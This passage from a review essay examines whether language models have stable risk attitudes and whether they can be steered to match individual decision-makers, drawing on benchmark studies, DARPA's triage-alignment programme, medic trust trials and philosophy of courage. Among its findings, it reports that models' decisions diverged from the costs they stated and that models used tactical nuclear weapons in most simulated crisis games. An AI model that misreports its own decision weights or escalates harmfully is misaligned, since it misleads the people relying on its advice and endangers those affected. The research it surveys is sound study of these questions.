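The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value \$21. At the same setting, 26 of the 28 models now bid that amount. The limited game never pays more than the unlimited one and sometimes pays less, so a person who would pay \$10 for the unlimited game should pay no more than \$10 for the limited one. A model that raises its bid from \$10 to \$21 is therefore offering more for a worse game. Buchanan and Foster's models always favoured the better investment when both appeared in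 the same question, so this kind of consistency may depend on seeing the options side by side.

Other changes gave similar results. When the models had \$10,000 and 100 rounds to play, about half of them bid \$100 a round, the most they could afford. Huang and colleagues also told the models that they were a crop sorter, a nurse or a computer manager, jobs with different incomes, because people who earn more can usually afford more risk. Only four to six of the models raised their bids with income as the researchers expected.

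Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but most patterns stayed the same. Training models to follow instructions lowered their bids in about half of the comparisons and seldom made the pattern of bids more human-like.

Huang and colleagues didn't give the same questions to people, but took their standard for human-like behaviour from earlier research. Some people would probably also work out the \$21 if they were told about the 20-toss limit, and bidding the expected value is reasonable for someone who doesn't mind risk. The stronger evidence against a stable attitude is that the same model can look cautious in one version of the game and indifferent to risk in another. A hospital that tests a model on a few familiar cases could therefore misjudge its attitude to risk.

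### Whether beliefs, costs and instructions fit together

Tests that use investments or coin tosses state the odds. A model advising a doctor has to estimate them, so a bold recommendation could come from a low estimate of the risk or from a high tolerance for error. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate these two explanations in medical diagnosis. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then work out which penalties for the possible outcomes would best explain the model's decisions, given its probabilities.

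Suppose a model rules out a disease when it puts the probability below 12.5%, defers between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnoses the disease above 50%. These choices make sense if missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, deferring has a loss of 0.5, which equals the expected loss from ruling the disease out at 12.5% ($0.125 \times 4$) and from diagnosing it at 50% ($0.5 \times 1$).

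The researchers can now ask the model to rate how bad each error is. If it rates a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, its rating doesn't match its decisions. They can also instruct it to use a ratio of ten and check whether its decisions shift enough to match it. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model becomes "more careful" when told to.

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent with their own probabilities. All of the models had difficulty describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting the costs they were given.

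The method assumes that a model's decision reflects the probability it states. If a model gives a probability of 10% but decides as if it were 30%, researchers will wrongly conclude that it puts a high weight on avoiding missed cases. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probability, and their results didn't change significantly. A probability also has a fixed meaning, unlike a danger rating, so researchers can check its calibration.

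A hospital can therefore run a model on a few hundred past cases and calculate from its decisions how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. The hospital shouldn't rely on asking the model, or assume that a line in the prompt has set the weights.

### Changing a model's attitude

In Wang and colleagues' tests, telling a model to be aggressive or cautious moved its questionnaire score in the intended direction, and by a large amount in models trained to follow instructions. But they found that further training changed risk preferences more reliably than prompts, which gave only rough control.

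Buchanan and Foster showed how precise such training can be. They picked two targets for Llama 3.1 8B, one almost risk neutral and one moderately risk averse, and adjusted the model's internal weights until its odds matched the formula:

| | Target $\beta$ | $\beta$ measured on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost risk neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 |
| Moderately risk averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 |

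The measured values fall slightly outside the margins of error that the paper's figures imply, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. Training also nearly removed the model's bias towards one position when the investments were identical. But the new questions were still choices between two investments, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model would be equally cautious in decisions about a patient. The researchers also chose the targets, whereas matching a particular person would require measuring that person's attitude to risk first.

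Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk without meaning to. In their 2024 working paper *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 30 models and found attitudes ranging from risk averse to risk seeking. Training a model to be harmless, helpful or honest made it more risk averse, and training it on all three made it the most cautious. They then had models predict companies' investment from transcripts of calls with shareholders and analysts. A little of this training improved the forecasts, but too much made them unduly low. A company that trains a chatbot to avoid harmful answers may therefore make its financial advice more cautious, and a test of harmfulness would not reveal the change.

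A model's attitude to risk can also depend on the subject of the question. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models for *framing effects*, in which a choice changes with its description although the outcomes stay the same. A plan that saves 200 of 600 soldiers is the same as one that loses 400, but people tend to take more risk when they are thinking about losses. In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne found that models often did the same, and that framing effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. An army that relied on a test using civilian scenarios could badly underestimate how much the wording of a briefing affects the model's advice.

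Payne later had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, a difference that a single score for its risk tolerance would not show.

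These were only games, and the models may have drawn on fiction and strategy books in which crises escalate. There is no real nuclear crisis to compare them with. The effect of the deadline is more informative than the number of nuclear strikes, because it comes from comparing the same model in similar games, and real decisions often have deadlines.

### What having a risk attitude can mean

Saying that a model has a risk attitude can mean only that it takes about the same amount of risk each time it is asked the same kind of question in the same words. There is good evidence that most of the models tested do this, and this consistency may be all a bank needs if it runs every payment through one fixed prompt. The bank can measure the error rates, decide whether they are acceptable, and measure again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

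It can also mean that the model has a coherent preference, so that one set of weights explains its choices however someone presents the options. The models tested meet this standard only in part. They recognise a plainly better investment and seldom prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, but the order of the options, the wording or an irrelevant extra option can change a close decision. This matters more for a doctor who types questions freely than for the bank, because two doctors could describe the same patient differently and get different advice without knowing why.

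People don't fully meet this standard either. Buchanan and Foster note that human attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life, so the fact that Grok 4 was bold in flying and careful in triage doesn't by itself show that it lacks a risk attitude. But colleagues learn over the years that a surgeon is careful in the operating theatre and reckless on a motorbike, while a company can replace a model with a new version overnight.

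In the most demanding sense, an attitude to risk is a disposition that persists in real use, through long conversations, deadlines, misleading information and serious consequences. None of these studies tests for that. Payne's games come closest in their pressure and complexity, and their results suggest that circumstances can matter as much as the model. A hospital could test for such a disposition by recording a model's probability and recommendation for each real patient, then checking whether the weight they imply for a missed case stays the same on quiet and busy days.

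## Experiments that fit a model to a person's way of deciding

If a hospital's language model takes more risks than the doctor it advises, the hospital might want to adjust the model until it makes the same choices as that doctor in new cases. Most research on predicting human choices has instead tried to predict what people in general will do.

### One model for many experiments

For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses. The resulting model, also called Centaur, covers tasks as different as gambling, memory and learning which slot machine pays best.

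The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant really made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for established psychological models. (These percentages are $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average error score in the paper: 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.)

Centaur may predict choices better than the psychological models partly because it has more information about each person. When it predicts someone's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous 49, so it can detect, for example, that the person is unusually cautious. The psychological models used one set of parameters for everyone. A fairer comparison would refit them to each person's early choices.

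Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. A model predicting the next choice is given the person's real choices so far, so its earlier errors don't carry over. When the model acts alone, each choice depends on its own previous ones, and errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues let Centaur act alone in three kinds of experiment and found human-like patterns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur's behaviour in this setting systematically diverges from human data. The earlier result is weak evidence against this divergence because it covers only three tasks.

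Other critics question what accurate prediction would prove. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of human thought and could equally well learn behaviour that no human would produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. A good forecast of a doctor's choice could still be useful to a hospital without an explanation. But the lack of a mechanism becomes a problem when a case is unlike anything in the training data, because past accuracy is then a poor reason to trust the forecast.

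Centaur may be more useful for studying people in general, which doesn't require any simulated participant to match a particular person. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans.

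Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't account for individual differences, and they would like to add facts such as age and personality. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using such facts to simulate specific kinds of people, for example a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits.

### Simulated people in four cities

A description of a person may not be enough for a language model to reproduce their attitude to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used surveys in which 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing chose between lotteries. The researchers gave two OpenAI models each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and told the models to answer as that person.

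The researchers measured risk aversion with the formula

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r},$$

where $U(x)$ is the value of winning $x$ and a higher $r$ means more risk aversion.

| City | Real people | Simulated by GPT-4o | Simulated by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Sydney lotteries offered an even chance of winning 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. Someone with the real respondents' $r$ would value it the same as a guaranteed 7.3. The equivalent amount is about 5.6 for o1-mini's simulated people and 1.7 for GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's would have taken a guaranteed 2 over the lottery.

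GPT-4o was too cautious in every city, and so was o1-mini except in Hong Kong, where it was too bold. Only GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but the surveys used different lotteries, so it may have been responding to the questions rather than to anything it had learned about the cities. Writing the prompts in Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing moved both models further from the real answers. With GPT-4o, the estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

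Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply a "one-size-fits-all" attitude to risk. Newer models might do better, but the study's method couldn't show that they matched individuals, because it calculates each person's $r$ from their age, gender, education and income. Two women of the same age, education and income get the same $r$, even if one always took the risky lottery and the other never did.

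### Why a good average isn't enough

Real choices seldom come with exact odds. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky studied 1,000 choices between gambles described only in words. One option might sound consistent but lack a big reward, while the other might appeal to people who enjoy the excitement of a larger gain. About 31 people made each choice.

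After training on 900 of the choices, GPT-4o predicted the share of people who would pick each option in the other 100, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The predictions are better than that error suggests, because with only 31 people per question, chance alone can move the observed share by up to 9 points. On gambles described in numbers, a model that combined psychological theory with machine learning did slightly better than GPT-4o.

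Marantz and Plonsky also asked language models to act as participants, some with personalities based on a psychological theory of choice. The predictions were less accurate with the personalities than without them.

A model can predict what share of people will choose an option without predicting what any one of them will choose. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, half of a hospital's surgeons would operate and half would wait. A model that predicts 50% every time is exactly right about the group, but it doesn't help predict the choices of Dr Adams, who always operates, or Dr Brown, who always waits. A model of Dr Adams has to be fitted to her own choices, and five choices, the number each of Marantz and Plonsky's participants made, would rarely be enough.

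### DARPA's attempt to match individuals

DARPA, the American military research agency, has made one of the most direct attempts to match a model to an individual. Its In the Moment programme concerns decisions such as battlefield triage, in which a medic who can't treat everyone at once must choose whom to treat first. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), a decision counts as difficult if the people trusted to make it disagree, nobody can point to a correct answer, and doubt about the facts, lack of time and clashing values all make the choice harder.

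The In the Moment programme compares an algorithm's decisions with those of trusted people, an idea borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers judge an algorithm's outline by whether it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. The programme's comparison can show that an algorithm decides as trusted people do, but not that those people decide well.

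Researchers measure a person's decision-maker attributes, steer an algorithm to show the same attributes, and then ask the person whether they would delegate to it. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says the programme defines trust as this willingness to delegate, and gives risk tolerance and rule following as examples of attributes that might matter. DARPA gave the evaluation to the contractor CACI, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the algorithms (DARPA, 2023), so the developers were not solely responsible for testing their own work.

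### Sixty-two triage scenarios

An early product of the programme was a dataset of 62 written scenarios. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used it to test whether prompts could steer small open models towards six attributes:

| Attribute | Meaning of a high level | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
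| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers outcomes that vary less, even if they are somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients and doesn't switch to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Does the most good for the group, even if some patients go without care | 21 |

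Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as showing a high or low level of an attribute. In one scenario about risk aversion, six casualties arrive and the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients personally, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, giving them a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The scientists labelled dividing the patients between the medic and the assistant as the risk-averse answer.

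Some arithmetic supports the label. Suppose that if the medic splits the patients, three have a 90% chance of survival and three have a 30% chance, while if the two work together, all six have a 60% chance. Either way, 3.6 patients survive on average. If the patients' fates are independent, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 0.95 with the split and 1.2 without it, so splitting is less risky by the dataset's definition. But many people would probably think it riskier to leave three patients with a novice, so this label isn't as obvious as Hu and colleagues meant it to be.

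To steer a model, they gave it a prompt describing someone with a high or low level of the attribute. They collected five answers under the "high" prompt and five under the "low" prompt. If the target was a high level, they scored each option as

$$\text{score} = n_{\text{high}} - n_{\text{low}},$$

where $n_{\text{high}}$ and $n_{\text{low}}$ are the numbers of times the model chose it under each prompt. The option with the highest score became the model's decision. For a low target, they reversed the signs.

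Suppose the target is high risk aversion. Under the "high" prompt, the model splits the patients twice and treats them together three times. Under the "low" prompt, it treats them together all five times. Subtracting the "low" counts from the "high" counts gives splitting a score of $2 - 0 = 2$ and treating them together a score of $3 - 5 = -2$. The method therefore chooses splitting, whereas a majority vote under the "high" prompt alone would choose treating them together. The subtraction corrects for the model's preference for one answer whatever the prompt.

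The results for Llama 2 13B, one of the best models in the test, fit this explanation. Collecting more answers under the target prompt alone didn't help, but subtracting the answers under the opposite prompt did:

| Llama 2 13B | Accuracy for high targets | Accuracy for low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 51% |
| Target prompt only | 80% | 76% |
| Five answers under each prompt, with subtraction | 83% | 86% |

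The starting figure of about 50% provides little information about the model. An unsteered model gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, so in a scenario with two options it matches one target and misses the other.

In the paper's main text, risk aversion and utilitarianism are the harder attributes, but in its appendix, fairness is the hardest. Only eight scenarios test risk aversion, so one different answer changes the accuracy on that attribute by 12.5 percentage points. The ranking of the attributes is therefore not very reliable.

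A model can also match the label for a reason unrelated to the attribute. In the scenario with six casualties, Llama 2 chose to split the patients because treating them together would supposedly lower overall survival. That reason concerns the average outcome, not how much the outcome might vary.

The test scored the models against labels rather than medics' actual decisions. Each scenario was written to display one attribute, and the model first read a prompt describing that attribute. An accuracy of 83–86% therefore shows that a model could often follow a description of a decision-maker, which is easier than matching a real person's decisions.

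### Later models and finer targets

Llama 2 came out in 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same dataset, using a target prompt but no subtraction. Accuracy on risk aversion was 50% for Llama 3.1 8B, 56% for a newer Mistral 7B, 62.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 87.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Newer or larger models weren't necessarily easier to steer. Averaged over all six attributes, none of the four did better than Llama 2 13B had with a prompt alone.

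The dataset may have been part of the problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found "frequent alignment errors" in it, so they revised the scenarios, expanded the set to 200 scenarios, and had people check them. On the new set, the majority answer from three GPT-4o responses matched 89% of high targets but only 49.5% of low ones. Their method has the model list the relevant facts, weight them and add up a score for each option. This raised accuracy on low targets to 68%, still far below the 90.5% on high ones.

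This gap would matter to a hospital that wanted a model to represent its staff. Some medics readily break protocol and others never do, and a model that tends to return to the "high" answer will misrepresent the first group more often. Current models may follow such prompts better than GPT-4o did, but that would need testing for low targets as well as high ones.

Most people also fall between high and low on an attribute. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method that sets targets from 0 to 1 on several attributes at once. A language model rates each option on each attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the target. If a medic's target is 0.8 for favouring deserving patients and 0.3 for favouring their own unit, an option rated 0.9 and 0.2 would beat one rated 0.4 and 0.6. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a similar separation between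 rating and choosing in its work for DARPA. This separation would let a medic inspect the ratings and object to them. It would also let the developers change the target without asking the language model to rate everything again.

### Whether medics would delegate to a similar AI

In CACI's evaluation, military medical staff judged such models. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64 of the 75 people recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of the 75 were combat medics.

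The evaluation used four attributes:

- merit focus, which is how far someone puts patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, which is how far someone favours patients from their own military unit
- personal safety, which is how far someone puts their own safety first when there may be danger
- search or stay, which is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have

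The evaluation did not measure risk aversion, although Turek had named risk tolerance as a possible attribute. It therefore doesn't show that a model can match a medic's risk tolerance. Whether a low score for personal safety would amount to courage is a separate question.

Participants answered questions that measured their attributes. They then saw decisions by an AI steered towards a profile similar to their own, one steered towards a dissimilar profile and an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each. Participants trusted the AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several.

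The correlation between alignment and trust is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$), but it is weak. How well an AI matched a medic accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the medic's trust ($0.22^2 \approx 0.048$). If both measures followed bell curves, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen AIs would have the higher trust rating only about 57% of the time.

The results for delegation look stronger. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring an AI by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%, for example. Participants whom McVay and colleagues call "delegators" chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. This figure apparently leaves out people who were unwilling to delegate, so it doesn't mean medics would delegate 85% of their decisions to an aligned AI.

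Alignment can correlate only weakly with trust even when people strongly prefer an aligned AI in direct choices, because some people give everyone high trust ratings and others give everyone low ones. Those habits don't affect one person's choice between two AIs. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) makes the same claim about alignment in its title, for medical triage and similar decisions. This article, from the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, may describe some of the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

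The comparison with an unsteered AI does not show how much *individual* matching contributes. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned and baseline AIs differed by more than people's attribute scores varied. If medics are fairly alike, most of the benefit might come from making the AI decide like a typical medic. Adding an AI steered to the average medic would test this. If participants chose it nearly as often as the one matched to them, there would be little reason to measure every medic separately.

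### Virtual reality and the British trials

Answers to written questions may not predict what medics do when there are casualties around them. McVay and colleagues therefore also put people in a virtual-reality emergency, where they could act more freely. The attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties, and effects involving proximity and a threat introduced during the exercise.

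This is useful evidence that the questions measure more than people's habits in answering questionnaires. But McVay and colleagues don't say how large these effects were, and nobody could be injured in the virtual emergency. The exercise also tested the measurements of people, and an AI that matches a medic's written answers might still fail to match what that medic does in virtual reality.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says the trials explored whether people are more likely to delegate to someone or something that shares their priorities. Participants worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a computer and then in virtual reality. The decision-making attributes included merit focus, affiliation focus and the weight given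 to a patient's length and quality of life.

Participants then reviewed decisions made by a "medic" and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate decisions to it. The medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with their own attributes, but they were told it was an AI only after the exercise. Dstl described the trials without giving results.

If participants don't know that the "medic" is an AI, their feelings about machines can't explain why they prefer an aligned one. But this design can't show that they would delegate to something they knew was an AI. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that someone might trust a colleague who shares their priorities but not software that makes identical decisions. DARPA's original plan also hid the source of each decision and included a human professional for comparison. A further trial could show some participants the same decisions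 and tell them that an AI made them.

### From a similar decision-maker to a good one

An AI that shares someone's priorities can still be bad at the job. For example, it might agree with a medic about who deserves help first but fail to recognise internal bleeding. Its judgement would match the medic's, but its poor predictions about patients would lead it to make decisions the medic wouldn't make.

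*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes mathematically when a person should let an AI make any decision that might arise. Even when the two share the same values and face the same problems, the person should do this only if they would defer completely to the AI's expectations about what will happen. If their values differ, the match has to be nearly perfect. These conditions apply to unlimited delegation, so a medic could reasonably delegate a narrower set of decisions to an AI that doesn't meet them, but would still need evidence about how accurate it is on those decisions.

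The person may also have priorities that nobody should copy. A medic with a strong affiliation focus might trust an AI that treats members of the medic's own unit before people with worse injuries. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. Matching this medic more closely would increase the medic's trust but make the decisions worse. An algorithm whose decisions fell within the normal range for medics would have the same fault if many medics shared this preference.

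The scenarios make this harder to detect because they were written to have no agreed right answer. Real triage mixes such choices with ordinary medical questions that have right answers, and a medic under fire may not know which kind they face. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't link their models' alignment to clinical usefulness or any other practical outcome. Their models also chose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a medic may first have to notice that there is a choice to make.

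DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as getting AI to a point where "we're willing to trust it and not be foolish to do so". The evaluation with military medics measured their willingness to trust. Judging whether that trust would be foolish requires different evidence, such as how often the AI misses a treatable injury and whether the medic notices.

The programme has since moved towards more delegation. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says that the second phase began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation" and adds cybersecurity as a subject. DARPA's *In the Moment* now includes the goal of developing a theory that predicts delegation across fields. According to Kitware, DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60%. Like the rate of agreement with an algorithm, this share could rise because the AI improved or because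 people stopped noticing its mistakes.

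## Arguments about whether a model can have judgement or courage

Suppose a medic scores low on "personal safety" and developers steer an AI to the same score. In a written scenario, the AI then chooses to cross open ground under fire to reach a wounded soldier, as the medic would. Someone might say that the AI recognises courage, that it chooses as a courageous person would, or that it is courageous, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

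To test whether a model recognises courage, researchers could give it descriptions of acts that differ in danger and motive, and compare its ratings with people's. To test whether it chooses as a courageous person would, researchers would need the real choices of people known for their courage, including some that led to personal loss. The model would have to make the same choices in new cases and under pressure. To be courageous, it would also need something to lose and a worthwhile reason for risking it, and no number of matching choices can establish either.

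### Definitions of courage

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes courage as a mean with regard to fear and confidence. Cowards fear too much, and rash people are too confident about real dangers. The courageous person fears the right things, in the right way and at the right time, and faces them because it is noble to do so. Someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be "a sort of madman or insensible person" in W. D. Ross's 1908 translation, rather than courageous.

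Aristotle also lists people who only seem brave. Some citizens stand and fight because the law punishes deserters and the city honours heroes. Professional soldiers know from experience that most alarms are false, but are the first to run when outmatched. Others are angry, or have always won before, or don't know how much danger they are in. For a while, all of them may act as a brave person would, so their actions alone don't show that they are brave.

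*Implicit theories of courage* (Rate, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reports four psychological studies of what people mean by "courage". According to their definition, as listed in Ashton's *Professional Courage* (2017), a courageous act is intentional, follows careful thought, involves a substantial risk to the person acting, and aims mainly at a good end. It may be done despite fear, but fear is not required.

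Dean's *What is Courage?* describes how people use the word, and people could be mistaken about what deserves praise. Half of its sample came from Yale and half from the US Air Force Academy. The two groups agreed despite their different politics, but neither is typical of the public. People also let luck affect their ratings. Pury (2010) reports that 152 participants rated otherwise identical acts as more courageous when the acts succeeded. A model trained on such ratings would probably do the same, and Petrov may be considered courageous partly because the alarm turned out to be false.

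### Why courage isn't risk tolerance

The formulas researchers use to measure risk tolerance account for how good the outcomes are on average and how much they vary, but not for who suffers if things go wrong. Suppose a rescue has a 50% chance of saving someone and a 5% chance of killing the rescuer. A rescuer who goes and a commander who sends somebody else accept the same odds. The formula could give them the same risk tolerance even though only the rescuer risks their own life.

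People can have a taste for risk without courage, or the reverse. A gambler who bets a month's wages may run from a fire, and Aristotle noticed that some men who are cowards in battle are confident about losing money. A bomb-disposal officer may hate risk and refuse every avoidable one, yet still walk up to the bomb because someone has to disarm it.

Sending other people into danger takes no courage in this sense, although the commander may need courage for another reason, such as the prospect of a court martial. The risk needn't be physical. A judge who releases a low-risk defendant just before an election is risking their job, and the bail judges who became more likely to follow recommendations to detain at such times were apparently avoiding that risk. An algorithm risks nothing by recommending release, but the judge still needs courage to act on that advice when it is unpopular.

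Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* describes a series of simulated dogfights in which an AI beat a human pilot 5–0. The AI often flew straight at its opponent and fired, which human pilots avoid because a collision would kill them and the shot is extremely difficult. It would be strange to call the AI braver. Nobody could die in the simulation, so the pilot's caution probably came from training for real aircraft.

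Simpson expects military AI to be neutral about risk, because it lacks both a soldier's wish to survive and the appetite for danger found in elite units. That may be true of a system built only to maximise its chance of winning. But a system with no wish to survive can still make cautious choices, as the risk-averse language models in Buchanan and Foster's investment tests did.

### What "personal safety" measures

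DARPA's In the Moment programme treats risk aversion and personal safety as different attributes. In Hu and colleagues' tests, risk aversion concerned how widely patients' outcomes might vary. Personal safety concerns danger to the medic, so it is closer to courage than anything else the programme measured.

A medic's score on it implies an exchange rate. In the rescue example, going makes sense only if

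$$0.5 \times \text{patient's life} > 0.05 \times \text{medic's life},$$

which means that the medic counts their own life as worth less than ten times the patient's. A medic with a lower score for personal safety would go at worse odds.

The score records what the medic chooses but not why. Someone might run to the casualty out of concern, to impress the unit, or because they haven't understood the danger. Aristotle would call only the first courage. The answers also come from written questions, where choosing the dangerous option puts no one at risk.

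The personal-safety attribute means something else when software makes the choice. An AI that tells a medic to run to a casualty is risking the medic's life, not its own. If the medic's own answers determined how much weight the AI gives to their safety, the advice may represent a decision the medic has already made, much as a living will does for a patient. If a different medic receives the same advice, somebody else chose the weight given to that medic's safety. A rescue robot does have a body, but losing it under fire costs money, so a low personal-safety score for a robot is simply sensible.

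### Judgement as setting the aims

The best-known argument that judgement will remain a human task comes from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) takes the distinction between prediction and judgement that Avi Goldfarb had helped develop for business decisions and applies it to war. Georgia Tech's account of the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and defines judgement as working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values.

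As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. A bank has both, because it sees millions of similar payments and knows it wants to stop fraud. An army may have neither, because the enemy hides and the government may not have decided what counts as winning. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring friction and controversy to war, and to make people more important. Their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), opens with the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that there is no model of war a commander can rely on at all times.

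This is a strong argument about who has the authority to set aims. A language model could propose that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm and give good reasons for that figure, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

The argument is weaker as a claim about ability. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested were already applying values when they weighed missed cases against false alarms, though perhaps nobody chose those values. Judgement also includes applying an aim to a case that nobody foresaw. A commander ordered to hold a bridge may find it full of refugees, and must work out what the people who gave the order would want. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before chatbots that could discuss such a case were widely available. How well today's models would handle it has to be tested, because a definition of judgement can't settle it.

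### Whether moral knowledge needs experience

The philosopher Frank DeVita argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that machines lack the ability to make such decisions. DeVita's reason is that these decisions combine facts about the situation with moral questions about what people owe one another, and that a machine can't learn to combine them.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg think that a properly trained AI could help people avoid common moral errors. Their main example is deciding who receives a donated kidney. Surveys would show which facts people consider relevant, such as medical compatibility and time on the waiting list. Developers would remove the influence of bias, add some ethical rules, and train an AI to apply the result to each patient.

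DeVita objects that a list of relevant facts doesn't determine how much each one should count. For example, people disagree about whether a patient's health should outweigh time on the waiting list, and the majority view in a survey may be wrong. He also cites research showing that people change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them, so the survey might not record how they normally decide.

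DeVita's deeper objection concerns how people acquire moral knowledge. He imagines an emergency department after a motorway pile-up, with more casualties than the staff can treat. As new casualties arrive, doctors keep revising both their medical assessments and their sense of what they owe each patient. He thinks they can do this because they have spent their lives among other people and learned how actions affect others. He compares this to knowing how a room will look from another spot, which people learn by moving around. A machine has no such experiences, so in his view it lacks this knowledge, even if its answers sound wise.

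The objections to the kidney proposal are good, but they also apply to people. A transplant committee has to choose weights that nobody can prove correct, and its members learned their values from a society with biases. DeVita argues that models can't respond to what matters ethically. As evidence, he cites a poisoning after someone consulted a chatbot and lawsuits that blame chatbots for a suicide and a murder, though he accepts that such cases are rare. Rare failures can make a system too dangerous to use, but they don't show that it lacks an ability altogether, just as a fatal mistake doesn't show that a doctor lacks one.

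The argument from experience is harder to assess. People learn a good deal of morality second-hand. A doctor who has never lost a child can learn from bereaved parents how to break the news to others. But that doctor has lost other things, and may understand the parents only because of those losses. The main dispute is whether a model can learn enough from written accounts without any experience of its own. The triage experiments don't resolve this, because their models chose from a fixed list of answers in a situation that didn't change as they chose. DeVita's emergency department would be a much better test. He recommends caution with these systems but does not call for a ban.

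### Answering for the decision

A model with excellent moral knowledge still couldn't be held accountable for a decision as a person can. It can produce an apology, but it can't lose a career or go to prison, and a grieving family may reasonably want someone who can face those consequences.

Simpson shows how this affects the person who stays accountable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37 of the second game. The move shocked commentators, and one expert at first thought it was simply bad, but people later saw it as the move that won the game.

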